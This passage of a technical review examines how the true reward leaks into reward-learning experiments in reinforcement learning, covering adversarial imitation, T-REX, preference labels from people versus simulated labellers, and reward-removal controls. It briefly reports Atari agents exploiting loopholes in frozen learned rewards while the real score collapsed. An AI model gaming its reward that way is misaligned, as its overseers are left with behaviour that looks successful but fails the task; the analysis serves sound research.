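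Adversarial imitation needed few demonstrations but a lot of simulation. The learner trained for 25 million steps on Hopper (500 rounds of 50,000) and 75 million on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon note that TRPO needed a comparable amount to train the experts on the true reward. Repeating the Hopper experiment therefore means training a good policy with that reward, then using about as much simulation again to train a second policy that is roughly as good.

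The result is strong evidence that a few hundred state-action pairs can be enough to recover skilled behaviour, but it saved no reward engineering.

### Where the true reward entered T-REX

An imitator that can at best match its demonstrator is of limited use when the demonstrator is poor. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, a method designed to outperform the demonstrator. T-REX starts with recordings ranked from worst to best. A network assigns a reward to each state and is trained with the Bradley-Terry formula to give higher totals to clips from higher-ranked recordings. Reinforcement learning then maximises the learned reward, and the resulting policy can outperform the best recording.

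T-REX beat the best recording in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout it scored 221 where the best recording had 32, and in Q\*bert it scored 32,346 against 800. It failed in the eighth game, Hero, scoring 0 against 13,235. The simulated robot HalfCheetah travelled 46.9 units after learning from nine recordings, the best of which reached 12.5.

Brown and colleagues describe T-REX as the first method to significantly outperform a demonstrator without ground-truth rewards or preference queries during training. That is largely accurate for the stage in which the policy learns. The true reward could still influence the results in several ways before and around that stage, though they also ran experiments that ruled out some of these.

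| Point of entry | Main experiments | Runs that avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Saved versions of an agent in training on the true reward | Novice human players, five Atari games |
| Rankings | True returns | Order of training; judgements of paid workers |
| Signals from the environment | Always-positive reward in Atari, so longer games earn more | None |
| Hand-written terms | The benchmark's penalty for effort, on the robots | Atari games |
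| Settings and checkpoints | Adjustments after poor scores; best of three training runs in Atari | None |
| Final evaluation | Game score or distance travelled | Not needed |

For the robots, the researchers trained an agent on the true reward with PPO, a successor to TRPO, and saved the policy after every five updates. Each saved policy supplied one demonstration of 1,000 steps. The demonstrations were poor because training had only just begun, but they improved from one to the next because the agent was maximising the true reward. In the driving game Enduro, PPO scored zero for the first 3,000 updates, so the researchers took demonstrations from update 3,100 onwards.

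Brown and colleagues ranked the recordings by true return. They argue that the learner must still work out why one recording is better than another. This is fair, since twelve recordings give only 66 comparisons, which contain far less information than a score at every step. But every comparison in the main experiments was correct, whereas people would get some wrong.

*Signals from the environment.* In Atari, Brown and colleagues passed the learned reward through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, which favours survival in any game that ends when the player runs out of lives. In Pong, T-REX favoured long games without a decisive win or loss. They attribute this to overfitting, though the positive reward would also encourage long games.

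In the T-REX experiments, the robots received the learned reward plus Gym's hand-written penalty for using their joints forcefully, which is part of the true reward. The researchers checked that an agent trained on the penalty alone does not move forward, so the learned reward was necessary. They did not report how T-REX performs without the penalty.

The researchers used the game score to choose some settings. In most games, they made sure the clip from the better recording came from no earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one, because this improved performance. In Enduro, training on short clips produced no points, so they switched to whole recordings with most frames removed. Without the score, someone could still have noticed that the car never overtook, but only by watching for it.

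The researchers hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network so that it could not read the score off the screen. They also hid other displays in particular games, such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest. Choosing what to hide requires knowledge of the game.

### How much the other T-REX runs restore

Brown and colleagues first corrupted the rankings on Hopper by randomly swapping neighbouring recordings, and found that T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. Exact returns are therefore unnecessary. However, these errors were random and mostly concerned recordings of similar quality, whereas people may repeat the same mistake, such as preferring a gait that looks lively but covers little ground.

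They then dropped the returns and ranked the robots' recordings by age, assuming that later ones are better. HalfCheetah did about as well as before with the poorest set of recordings (51.4 against 46.9). Hopper did worse (10.7 against 15.1) but still far surpassed its best recording, which reached 3.7. This version needs no labelling, and a person practising a skill could in principle supply such a sequence. In the experiment, however, later recordings were better only because the agent had been training on the true reward, so their order still contained information about that reward.

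In another experiment, T-REX learned from human rankings instead of rankings based on the true reward. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, read a short description of the game's goal and watched pairs of PPO recordings. Six workers judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. The labels agreed with the true ranking for 88% of pairs in Breakout but only 59% in Enduro. T-REX still beat the best recording in five of the eight games, with 253 points in Breakout. In Enduro it scored 0.03, compared with 587 when it learned from the true rankings.

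In one set of runs, the researchers replaced the trained demonstrator with recordings of novice human players in five games. T-REX beat the best of them in three games, including Q\*bert, where it scored 6,869 against 875. It scored lower in Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600), where the player has to navigate a maze and balance several objectives. However, the researchers used the true game scores to rank the human recordings.

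Humans supplied the labels in one experiment and the demonstrations in another, but never both in the same run. A task without a score requires both. The partial successes make it plausible that T-REX would work with human labels and demonstrations together for some tasks, particularly Q\*bert and Space Invaders, where both kinds of run succeeded. Enduro is a reason for caution, because human labels alone were enough to ruin performance there.

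### Demonstrations from people and from trained agents

Orsini and colleagues tested whether results with synthetic demonstrations predict results with human ones. Their ten tasks pair eight environments with demonstrations from trained agents or humans. Five environments are Gym robots, for which they recorded an agent trained on the environment's reward. The other three, turning a pen, opening a door and hammering a nail, come from Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand. A public dataset provided recordings of trained agents for all three and usable recordings of a human operator for the door and the hammer. Every task used eleven recordings, keeping only every twentieth step.

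The researchers built one program that could reproduce most published variants of adversarial imitation. They first trained more than 120,000 agents with 57 settings drawn at random, discarded the options that clearly did badly, and trained another 250,000 or more with 43 settings. Further experiments brought the total above 500,000. They scored each agent on its average true return over the course of training, so faster learners scored higher.

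They compared two options, such as two reward formulas, by the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents with each option. The best of 13 randomly chosen configurations exceeds this level about half the time, since the chance that all 13 fall below it is 0.95¹³, or roughly 0.5. The comparison therefore applies to someone who can try 13 configurations and identify the best, which normally requires a true reward.

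The best choices depended on who had given the demonstrations.

| Choice | Trained agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | log D − log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) |
| Input to the discriminator | State and action, on most tasks | State only |
| Size of the discriminator | Matters little above a minimum | Smaller is better |
| Constraints against overfitting | Important mainly on harder tasks | More important |

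Orsini and colleagues suggest that the reward formulas differ because they penalise departures from the expert differently. With an ideal discriminator D, log D − log(1 − D) minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the policy's distribution of visits to the expert's, while −log(1 − D) minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose a policy spends 1% of its time in states that the expert never visits and otherwise matches the expert's visits. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is then infinite, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.0035, or half a percent of its maximum of ln 2.

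A severe penalty does little harm if the learner can match the expert exactly. This is more likely with a synthetic expert, which acted in the same environment as the learner, with the same controls and time limit. The human operators worked under different conditions. They could end the recording when they considered the job done, and some took more than 200 steps, while the learner always had to act for exactly 200. Even if the learner opened the door perfectly, it could not match how often the humans visited each state.

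The time limit may also explain why the discriminator did better without actions. A learner with less time than the person has to make the same movement faster, so it should pass through similar states with different actions. A discriminator that sees the actions penalises this difference. People also pause to think, so waiting can be the most typical action in a state even though only moving advances the task.

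The human data covered only two tasks, both with the same simulated hand, and Orsini and colleagues say that it is hard to generalise from them. The human recordings also followed different episode rules from the synthetic ones, so some of the reversal may come from the rules rather than from who made the recordings. That effect could still matter in practice, because people often record under looser rules than an agent's, but it would not reflect human skill.

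The score is also an imperfect measure of success on the human tasks. The environment gives the highest reward for a fully open door, but the operator may have stopped slightly earlier. Some hammer recordings have low returns, and the researchers suspect these attempts failed. They still consider the environment's reward a reasonable measure of the trained policies.

### Learned rewards against hand-crafted ones

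Even with human demonstrations, a learned reward saves work only if it performs well enough compared with a hand-written formula. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *BC-IRL* on a small task where a point must move around an obstacle to a goal.

Their method differs from adversarial imitation in how it adjusts the reward. After each policy update, it compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's and changes the reward so that an update on the new reward would bring the two closer. The aim is to learn a reward that guides the agent in places the recordings do not cover. In a version of the task without the obstacle, adversarial methods learned a high reward along the recorded paths and a uniformly low one elsewhere, which gave no direction to an agent that started away from the paths.

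The researchers learned a reward from 100 demonstrations and then used it to train new policies from unfamiliar starting points. They compared it with two rewards written by hand. One paid out only at the goal. The other paid for progress at every step:

r_t = d_{t−1} − d_t

where d_t is the distance to the goal at time t. Without discounting, the sum over an episode is the starting distance minus the final distance. An agent that starts 1.4 units away and finishes 0.2 units away earns 1.2, whichever route it took. This is potential-based shaping with the negative distance as the potential.

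The sparse reward brought the agent no closer to the goal. The learned reward, which took 100 demonstrations and millions of steps of reward learning, did bring it closer, but the dense hand-crafted reward, a single line of code, did better still. The evidence is thin because the learned reward's results varied a lot. Over three training runs, the agents finished 0.79 units from the goal on average, with a standard error of 0.65. The task also suits a hand-crafted formula because the designer knows where the goal is and can measure the distance to it, whereas a task like scrambling an egg has no such distance to measure.

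Szot and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they moved a learned reward to new goals. In a simulated reaching task, they learned rewards from 100 demonstrations with goals in a cube 0.2 metres wide, then enlarged the cube to 0.55 metres. A policy trained from scratch on the BC-IRL reward succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 34% for one trained on a reward from an adversarial method. Policies trained on the original goals by cloning and adversarial imitation succeeded 35% and 37% of the time, but the comparison with them is uneven because they had no practice on the new goals. The experiment also included no hand-crafted reward, although the distance formula would have been easy to apply to reaching.

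In the T-REX experiments, Brown and colleagues also trained agents directly on Gym's hand-crafted reward. Hopper travelled 15.8 units using the reward learned from its best set of recordings, and 15.9 using Gym's. HalfCheetah travelled 143 units with the learned reward and 199 with Gym's. Ant travelled 7 units with the learned reward, far less than the 182 it travelled with Gym's or the 55 in its best recording.

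A learned reward may also train a good policy without ranking behaviour as the true reward does. *DiffAIL* (2023), which builds the discriminator from a diffusion model, reports the correlation between returns under the learned reward and true returns on four robots, a check that requires the true reward. For standard adversarial imitation the correlations were 97%, 54%, −89% and 92%, so on one robot the learned reward tended to be higher when true performance was lower. DiffAIL's own rewards reached at least 97% on all four, though a later paper reports 77% to 92% for the same method.

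### Experts in recent papers

In *SD2AIL*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model to generate additional demonstrations that resemble the expert's, and mix these with the originals at a ratio of seven to one. With a single original demonstration, their learner reached a return of 5,345 on Ant, compared with 4,228 for what they call "human expert demonstrations".

The demonstrations came from trained agents, not humans. Li and colleagues took the Ant, Walker and HalfCheetah data from *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, which had used Ho and Ermon's recordings. The Hopper data came from *DiffAIL*, which trained an agent on the environment for a million steps and recorded it. *DiffAIL* also states that all recordings of a task come from the same trained policy. The Ant score also points to Ho and Ermon's recordings, since their TRPO expert scored 4,228.37.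 The HalfCheetah scores do not match (4,663 and 4,463), but the stated sources leave little doubt about where the data came from.

The learner surpassed a policy that someone had trained on the true reward about nine years earlier. The mislabelling makes the result appear to show that an agent can surpass human skill after watching one human performance. The return of 5,345 is also the highest the researchers observed, and they needed the true reward to find it.

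Chirra and colleagues also relied on trained experts in their 2025 search for new reward formulas. These two recent papers show that the practice continued for years after Orsini and colleagues warned against relying on it, but they are too few to establish how common it is in 2026.

### Can a synthetic expert stand in for a person?

Researchers use synthetic experts because they can record as many trajectories as they need, know how good each one is, and give every method identical data. The learner never receives the reward, so its success shows that the demonstrations were sufficient. On this view, the expert is a controlled stand-in for a person, and its training history is irrelevant. Brown and colleagues similarly write that T-REX requires only a demonstrator with some internal goal.

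The argument is right about what the learner receives, except for leaks such as an added penalty. But Orsini and colleagues' results are evidence against treating synthetic demonstrators as an accurate stand-in for human ones. A researcher who tuned adversarial imitation on their synthetic data would choose the reward log D − log(1 − D) and give the discriminator both states and actions. On the human data, both choices did worse than the alternatives. A ranking of methods on synthetic data could also be wrong, because a method's rank depends on settings that suit one kind of demonstrator.

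Adversarial imitation can also learn from human demonstrations. In the same study, Orsini and colleagues used only eleven human recordings for each of the door and hammer tasks, and they believe they were the first to solve these tasks by imitation from human recordings. Kostrikov and colleagues had earlier collected demonstrations in virtual reality from a person who steered the gripper of a simulated arm to reach a block or push it next to another. With 600 full recordings and the uncorrected reward −log(1 − D), the agent failed entirely, but with the correction for episode endings it quickly learned the tasks. No trained expert was involved, and the researchers used a sparse success reward to evaluate the result.

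These successes support a narrower version of the defence, which is that in some simulated manipulation tasks, people can supply demonstrations good enough for a method first developed on synthetic ones. They are weaker evidence of how many demonstrations people would have to give. Recordings of one trained policy closely resemble each other, as DiffAIL acknowledges in explaining why even a standard discriminator recognised more than 80% of the expert's unseen behaviour. People vary more, so a single human recording may be less informative than a single synthetic one.

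The defence is weakest for tasks that a person could not readily demonstrate. A person can guide a gripper or play Breakout, but it is hard to see how anyone would operate the 17 controls of Ho and Ermon's humanoid throughout a walk. There may be no human demonstrator for the synthetic expert to replace, and without the true reward the researchers would have had no recordings to imitate.

A fair test would record people and trained agents on the same tasks, with the same controls, time limits and rules for ending an episode, then tune and compare methods separately on each set of demonstrations. If the same methods and settings worked best on both sets, synthetic experts would be a reasonable substitute for human ones. Orsini and colleagues' data come closest to such a test, but the episode rules differed between the two sets, so it is unclear how much of the gap in results is due to the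 demonstrators being human.

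## Experiments comparing human labels with labels computed from the true reward

Labels are easier to compare fairly than demonstrations because a person and a program can judge the same kind of clips while the rest of the training stays the same. Christiano and colleagues came close to this comparison in 2017, when they trained agents on human labels, on labels that a simulated labeller computed from the true reward, and on the true reward itself.

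### One method, three sources of reward

The policy trained on the reward network r̂ while new comparisons kept coming in. The labeller could also call a tie or decline to answer. In most experiments, r̂ was the average of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the answers. A program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions differed most, though on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

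Most of the human labellers were contractors unfamiliar with the algorithm. They took three to five seconds per answer, for a total of 30 minutes to 5 hours of work per experiment. The researchers scored all agents on the true reward. To avoid giving agents other information about the task, they blacked out the score on the Atari screens and removed informative episode endings.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, 700 human labels were as useful as about 350 to 700 labels computed from the true reward. On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 labels per game from contractors did about as well as agents trained on the same number of computed labels, or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the shortfall came from labelling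 errors, disagreements between contractors labelling the same run, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated the labels on a few kinds of situation.

These ratios are rough because each human result comes from a single run, while the other results average five runs on the robots and three on Atari. Training on a learned reward was also less stable than training on the true one. For two of the robots, one of the researchers labelled the clips, not a contractor.

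More information from the true reward did not always help. Robots trained with 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward r̂ also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward. Robots did much worse when r̂ was fitted to each clip's exact total true reward than when it was fitted to comparisons.

### Where people helped and where they did not

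On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels clearly worked better than labels computed from the true reward. The researchers had asked the labellers to prefer clips in which the robot stands upright, and to use speed only to break ties. Ant's hand-crafted reward also contains a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

In Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points. Human labellers rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels beat the one trained on the game's score. DQN, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, does about as well as the label-trained agent using the score alone, so the advantage was partly due to a weak baseline.

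Human labels worked less well than simulated ones in Q\*bert, a game about hopping on cubes to change their colour. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because clips of under two seconds are confusing to watch. Simulated labels are computed from the points scored, so they don't depend on understanding the scene. The agent trained on them eventually came close to the performance reached with the true reward.

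The true reward also influenced the human labels, because the researchers knew what each benchmark rewarded when they wrote the labelling instructions. For the hopping robot, the first priority was moving its centre to the right, with height as the tie-breaker. For a pair of linked pendulums, the instructions ranked a steady intermediate position above being high for part of the clip and low for the rest, which is a rule for adding up reward over time. The Atari contractors had to play each game for five minutes, then read which events were good and which were very bad. Writing such instructions is reward engineering in plain language. It is probably easier than writing a formula, because people can see whether a robot is upright without anyone defining "upright" in terms of joint angles.

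### Backflips

Christiano and colleagues also trained behaviours for which no benchmark has a reward. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, given in less than an hour. HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 answers, and an Enduro car learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

This is a different kind of evidence from the benchmark results because people's judgements replaced the reward function. There was no reward for a simulated labeller to look up, no trained expert to record and no score to tune against, although the researchers reused the settings from their benchmark experiments.

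The researchers' measure of success was weak. They provided the human labels themselves and judged the result by watching whether it met a goal stated in words. Their published videos show Hopper landing upright and flipping again, but they reported no success rate and did not compare it with an agent trained on a hand-crafted backflip reward.

### When the demonstrations and the labels both come from people

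*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined human demonstrations with human labels on nine games, which none of the T-REX runs did. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The agent first imitated the recordings and then trained on rewards from a network fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons, which would take about nine hours to label at the researchers' rate of 750 an hour. The demonstrations took much less time, with the five recordings of Montezuma's Revenge totalling about 20 minutes of play. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

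Most runs used a simulated labeller, but some used labels from human contractors. Human labels beat simulated ones only in Beamrider. They did about as well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Ordinary mistakes explain part of this. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues made the simulated labeller err at similar rates, performance fell only a little in most games but badly in Montezuma's Revenge.

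The contractors also judged clips by things other than the score. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game deducts no points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In games that require exploration, they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be making progress, which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour. In Christiano and colleagues' Enduro experiment, labellers had helped the agent by rewarding apparent progress in the same way.

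Not all of these labels were clearly wrong. A labeller can reasonably dislike seeing the character die, and a low score then partly measures disagreement between the labeller and the benchmark. But nobody wants an agent that stands still or drops the ball on purpose, so the labels also failed by the contractors' own standards.

The agent trained on error-free simulated labels scored lower than the agent trained on the true score in seven of the nine games, for example 85 against 310 in Breakout and 500 against 12,400 in Seaquest. One reason is that, as the theory predicts, even error-free rankings do not show how much better one clip is than another. Ibarz and colleagues note that the comparison was uneven, since the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's steps.

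### Labelling throughout training, and its cost

Labellers need to keep comparing behaviour as the policy trains. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, Pong agents that learned only from early comparisons sometimes failed to score, even though a simulated labeller had judged every comparison correctly. An untrained policy visits only some of the situations that matter, so the reward network learns only part of the true reward, and the policy then maximises that part.

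A reward network from a successful run can fail in a similar way. Ibarz and colleagues froze these networks and used them to train new agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes that raised the learned reward while the game score collapsed. The researchers saw no persistent reward hacking when labelling continued during training, because the labeller could penalise a loophole as soon as the policy began to use it.

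This affects how much labour a learned reward saves. People may have to provide more labels whenever someone retrains the policy, whereas anyone can reuse a working hand-crafted formula to train another agent without further human work.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels take about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of training on a rented machine cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost about as much as labelling. The estimate leaves out the time researchers spend writing instructions, supervising contractors and building the labelling tool. Atari games also already have a score that can serve as the reward, so labelling saves no work there. It more plausibly saved time on the backflip, where less than an hour of human answers replaced an unknown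 number of hours of drafting a reward function and retraining.

### Simulated labellers that make mistakes

Since human labels are slow to collect, researchers have tried to make simulated ones more realistic. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around labellers with specific weaknesses. The choice between clips A and B follows the Bradley-Terry model with two added settings, β and γ:

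P(A preferred to B) = exp(βV_A) / (exp(βV_A) + exp(βV_B)), with V = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t

where r_t is the true reward at step t of a clip with H steps. The number β sets how reliably the labeller picks the better clip, and γ sets how well it remembers the beginning. The benchmark includes these variants:

- A noisy labeller with β = 1 picks the better clip 73% of the time when the totals differ by one point, and 99% of the time when they differ by five.
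- An error-prone labeller reverses one answer in ten, however obvious the right answer is.
- A short-sighted labeller with γ = 0.9 gives the first step of a 25-step clip only 8% of the weight of the last.
- Two others decline to answer when both clips are bad, or call a tie when the totals are close.

Lee and colleagues tested an updated version of the 2017 method and another method, PEBBLE, on four simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. PEBBLE lets the agent explore before it asks any questions, so that the first clips are varied enough to be worth comparing. Both methods did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly with the noisy and error-prone labellers. On the hardest robot, labellers who could skip a question or call a tie were more useful than one who always named a winner.

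The error-prone labeller's rate of one mistake in ten is close to what Ibarz and colleagues measured in people, so a method tested only with perfect labels may perform worse with real ones. However, even these labellers compute their answers from the true reward. Random mistakes average out over enough labels, but if a contractor prefers hitting the ball to scoring, the network would only learn that preference more precisely from more labels. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers may not exactly match human behaviour.

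### A hundred crowd workers

The largest comparison is in *Uni-RLHF*, for which Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics to compare 2,000 pairs of clips for each task. The researchers fitted a reward network to the answers, used it to assign rewards to an existing set of recordings, and trained a policy on those recordings without further interaction (offline reinforcement learning). They also trained policies using rewards learned from simulated labels, and using the benchmark's own reward or a hand-written one.

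The paper's summary describes the results as "competitive" with well-designed manual rewards. The table gives averages from the paper's detailed results. IQL, CQL and TD3BC are offline learning algorithms. On the robot and maze tasks, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert, and the two figures in a cell are for a simple reward network and a transformer.

| Tasks | Manual reward | Simulated labels | Crowd labels |
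|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 / 69.9 | 73.3 / 69.1 |
| Walking robots, CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 / 52.1 | 50.1 / 55.7 |
| Walking robots, TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 / 63.3 | 51.9 / 71.8 |
| Mazes, IQL | 57.2 | 58.9 / 57.7 | 55.9 / 56.1 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 59.4 | 53.5 / 55.4 | 49.3 / 54.1 |
| Driving, success rate | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Breakout, points | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Q\*bert, points | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

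"Competitive" fits the results for the mazes, driving and Q\*bert. It is generous for the walking robots, where crowd labels lowered the score by 10% to 15% with IQL and by about a third with CQL. In Breakout, the agent trained on crowd labels earned less than half as many points as the one trained on the true reward, though the latter's results varied widely over the three runs. The driving average combines better results with crowd labels on left turns (0.70 against 0.53) and worse results on cruising (0.62 against 0.71).

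Crowd labels and simulated labels performed about equally well in most rows of the results table. On Atari, crowd labels had the higher average in all five games, and Yuan and colleagues write that they consistently did better there. But in Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

The researchers took steps to make the workers' answers consistent, so this result may be weaker evidence than it looks that simulated labels can stand in for human ones. For cruising, the workers followed an ordered list of rules. They were to prefer a car that reached the end, then one that stayed on the road without a collision, then the faster car if the speeds differed by more than three metres per second, and then the car that kept to the target lane. The workers also saw five worked examples, and the researchers discarded labels from anyone who agreed too rarely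 with the experts. On the left-turn task, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98%. People who apply a fixed rule this accurately resemble a simulated labeller, regardless of their own preferences.

The list of rules replaced an eight-term driving reward that the researchers had reached only after several rounds of adjustment. Ranking rules by priority is probably easier than choosing eight weights, so the list may reduce the work, but someone still had to specify the task.

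For the driving tasks, the workers labelled recordings of two agents that the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning, one that succeeded 40% to 80% of the time and another that succeeded at least 95% of the time. Some of the skill was therefore in the data before anyone labelled it. Yuan and colleagues left the expert recordings out of the Atari data because plain imitation would have been enough there. They avoided the problem in a smaller demonstration, in which a two-legged robot learned continuous front flips from 200 human answers given while it trained. The evidence for this result, as for the backflip, is a video.

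### Vision-language models as labellers

More recent work tries to replace some or all of the labellers with vision-language models, which process images and text together. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) use such a model to score how closely each frame matches a description like "open the door", then label the clip with the higher total as preferred. These scores are crude, and followed the door's progress only loosely even on a recording of an expert.

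Ghosh and colleagues therefore check each label against the reward network. If the network gives the label a probability p, the disagreement is −log p, which is 0.11 for p = 0.9 and 3.0 for p = 0.05. The program accepts labels with low disagreement, reverses those with high disagreement, and sends a sample of the rest to a person. It also uses the person's answers to adapt the vision-language model to the environment. On five simulated manipulation tasks, they report equal or better success than earlier methods with up to half as many human annotations. If both models made the same mistake, the program would accept the label without human review.

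*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) divides the work in the same way: a model labels first, and an "oracle" corrects selected labels. An oracle can be a person or a program that looks up the true reward. The difference matters more than usual here because these methods send the oracle the pairs that the models find difficult. A program with the true reward labels difficult pairs as reliably as easy ones, whereas people probably make most of their mistakes when the two options are close. A reduction in oracle feedback measured with a simulated labeller could therefore be smaller with human labellers.

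Other methods get all their labels from a model, and these labels are noisy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a training loss that suits them, the absolute error. If the reward network gives a label a probability of only 1%, the usual loss is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the probability falls. The absolute error never exceeds 1, so a few badly wrong labels do less damage. But potential-based shaping is by definition added to another reward, so it still needs a task reward.

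*VLP* (2025) trains a model to judge pairs of robot videos against a written instruction. The researchers assemble its training pairs partly according to how close to optimal each recording is, so someone must already know what counts as good behaviour.

### What simulated labels can predict about people

A successful experiment with simulated labels shows that the algorithm can learn the task from a certain number of correct comparisons. An algorithm that fails with thousands of correct comparisons is unlikely to succeed with human ones. Simulated labels are also the cheapest way to test which of two algorithms needs fewer labels.

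Human labels did better than computed ones on Ant and in Beamrider and worse in Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, so results with computed labels are neither an upper nor a lower limit on what people would achieve. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) lists three ways in which its simulated labels are unrealistic. The labels are exact returns, which people find hard to give, they cover more of the data than people could feasibly label, and they contain no errors. Researchers can correct for all three without hiring anyone. Early and colleagues corrected for the lack of errors by adding noise, which their method tolerated fairly well.

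A labeller who sees the task differently from its designer is harder to simulate, because nobody can program those differences into a simulated labeller without first studying real labellers on that task. Such differences may be common. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which Kim and colleagues found high rates of disagreement between human and simulated labels.

Simulated labels are therefore most informative about tasks where a short clip shows what matters, the instructions leave little room for interpretation, and one wrong answer in ten does little harm. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot tasks mostly meet these conditions, and for them a user might plan for up to twice as many human labels as simulated ones. Q\*bert does not meet the first condition, and Montezuma's Revenge does not meet the last. Labels cannot be simulated for a task with no reward, such as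 the backflip, so only an experiment with people can show whether the method works.

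## Control experiments that remove or falsify the reward

An agent trained on a learned reward can succeed for reasons largely unrelated to that reward. A direct check is to replace the learned reward with one that contains no information about the task, such as a constant, while changing nothing else. If the agent does about as well, the learned reward did not produce the result. Researchers have run such controls on simulated robots, fixed datasets and language models, and in each area some uninformative rewards have worked surprisingly well.

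### Episode endings as a hidden reward

Suppose a walking robot receives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does, and its episode ends when it falls or after 1,000 steps. It collects 100 if it falls at step 100 and 1,000 if it stays up. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the returns are about 63 and 100, so staying up still earns more. The robot therefore learns to balance, although its reward is the same in every state. The information about falling comes from the rule that ends the episode, which the benchmark's designers wrote with the task in mind.

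A reward of −1 per step has the opposite effect. Falling at step 100 now gives a total reward of −100 and staying up gives −1,000, so the best policy is to fall over immediately. But the same reward works well for a task that ends on success. A robot arm that reaches its target in 20 steps gets −20, while one that never gets there gets −1,000, so the agent learns to finish quickly.

Adversarial imitation often includes such a constant by accident. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, and log D, another common choice, is never positive. If the discriminator has learned nothing and its output D is 0.5 for every state and action, the two rewards are constants of 0.69 and −0.69. As a control, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed an untrained discriminator's output at 0.5 and trained Hopper, the one-legged robot, on −log(1 − D). Without demonstrations, the agent reached a return of about 1,000,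 roughly a third of the expert's and more than behavioural cloning achieved.

Hopper's benchmark reward is 1 for each step the robot stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A robot that stood still for all 1,000 steps would score about 1,000, so an agent with that score may have learned little more than how to balance. In other experiments, a Hopper return of 3,500 is therefore good evidence that the agent learned something from its demonstrations, but a return of 1,000 is not.

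*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tiny tasks designed to expose this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or move to a third state, which ends the episode. In one task every step earns 1, so the expert keeps going, and in the other every step earns −1, so the expert ends the episode as soon as it can. An unbiased imitator should pass both, because the demonstrations show which behaviour to copy.

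The researchers ran three public implementations of Ho and Ermon's algorithm, mostly with default settings. Two of them matched the expert on tasks where staying alive was desirable and did worse than random where it was undesirable. The third did the reverse. An experimenter who tried only one of them, on a robot that must not fall, could easily have credited the algorithm with a result that came from the sign of its reward.

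Learning from comparisons has a related weakness. On the same two tasks, an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method performed like an expert in some runs and like a random policy in others. It compared clips of equal length, which always have the same total reward in these tasks, so the labels contained no information and the network kept its initial reward. As the theory predicts, comparing clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. That constant is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but when episodes can end early, it determines whether the agent prolongs them or cuts them short.

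Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by no longer ending episodes when a robot fell. They also shifted the learned rewards to average zero, because comparisons don't determine their overall level. If falls had still ended episodes, this arbitrary level could have affected whether the robots tried to stay up.

### Learning a reward for the end of the episode

Kostrikov and colleagues trace the bias in adversarial imitation to an unstated assumption that the agent earns zero after the episode ends. Zero is attractive if the alternative is a string of negative rewards, and unattractive if the alternative is a string of positive ones. They therefore add an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end of the episode and never leaves. An extra input equals 1 in this state and 0 elsewhere, so the discriminator can recognise it and learn a reward for it, r_abs. The return from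 the last real step, T, becomes

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r_abs / (1 − γ)

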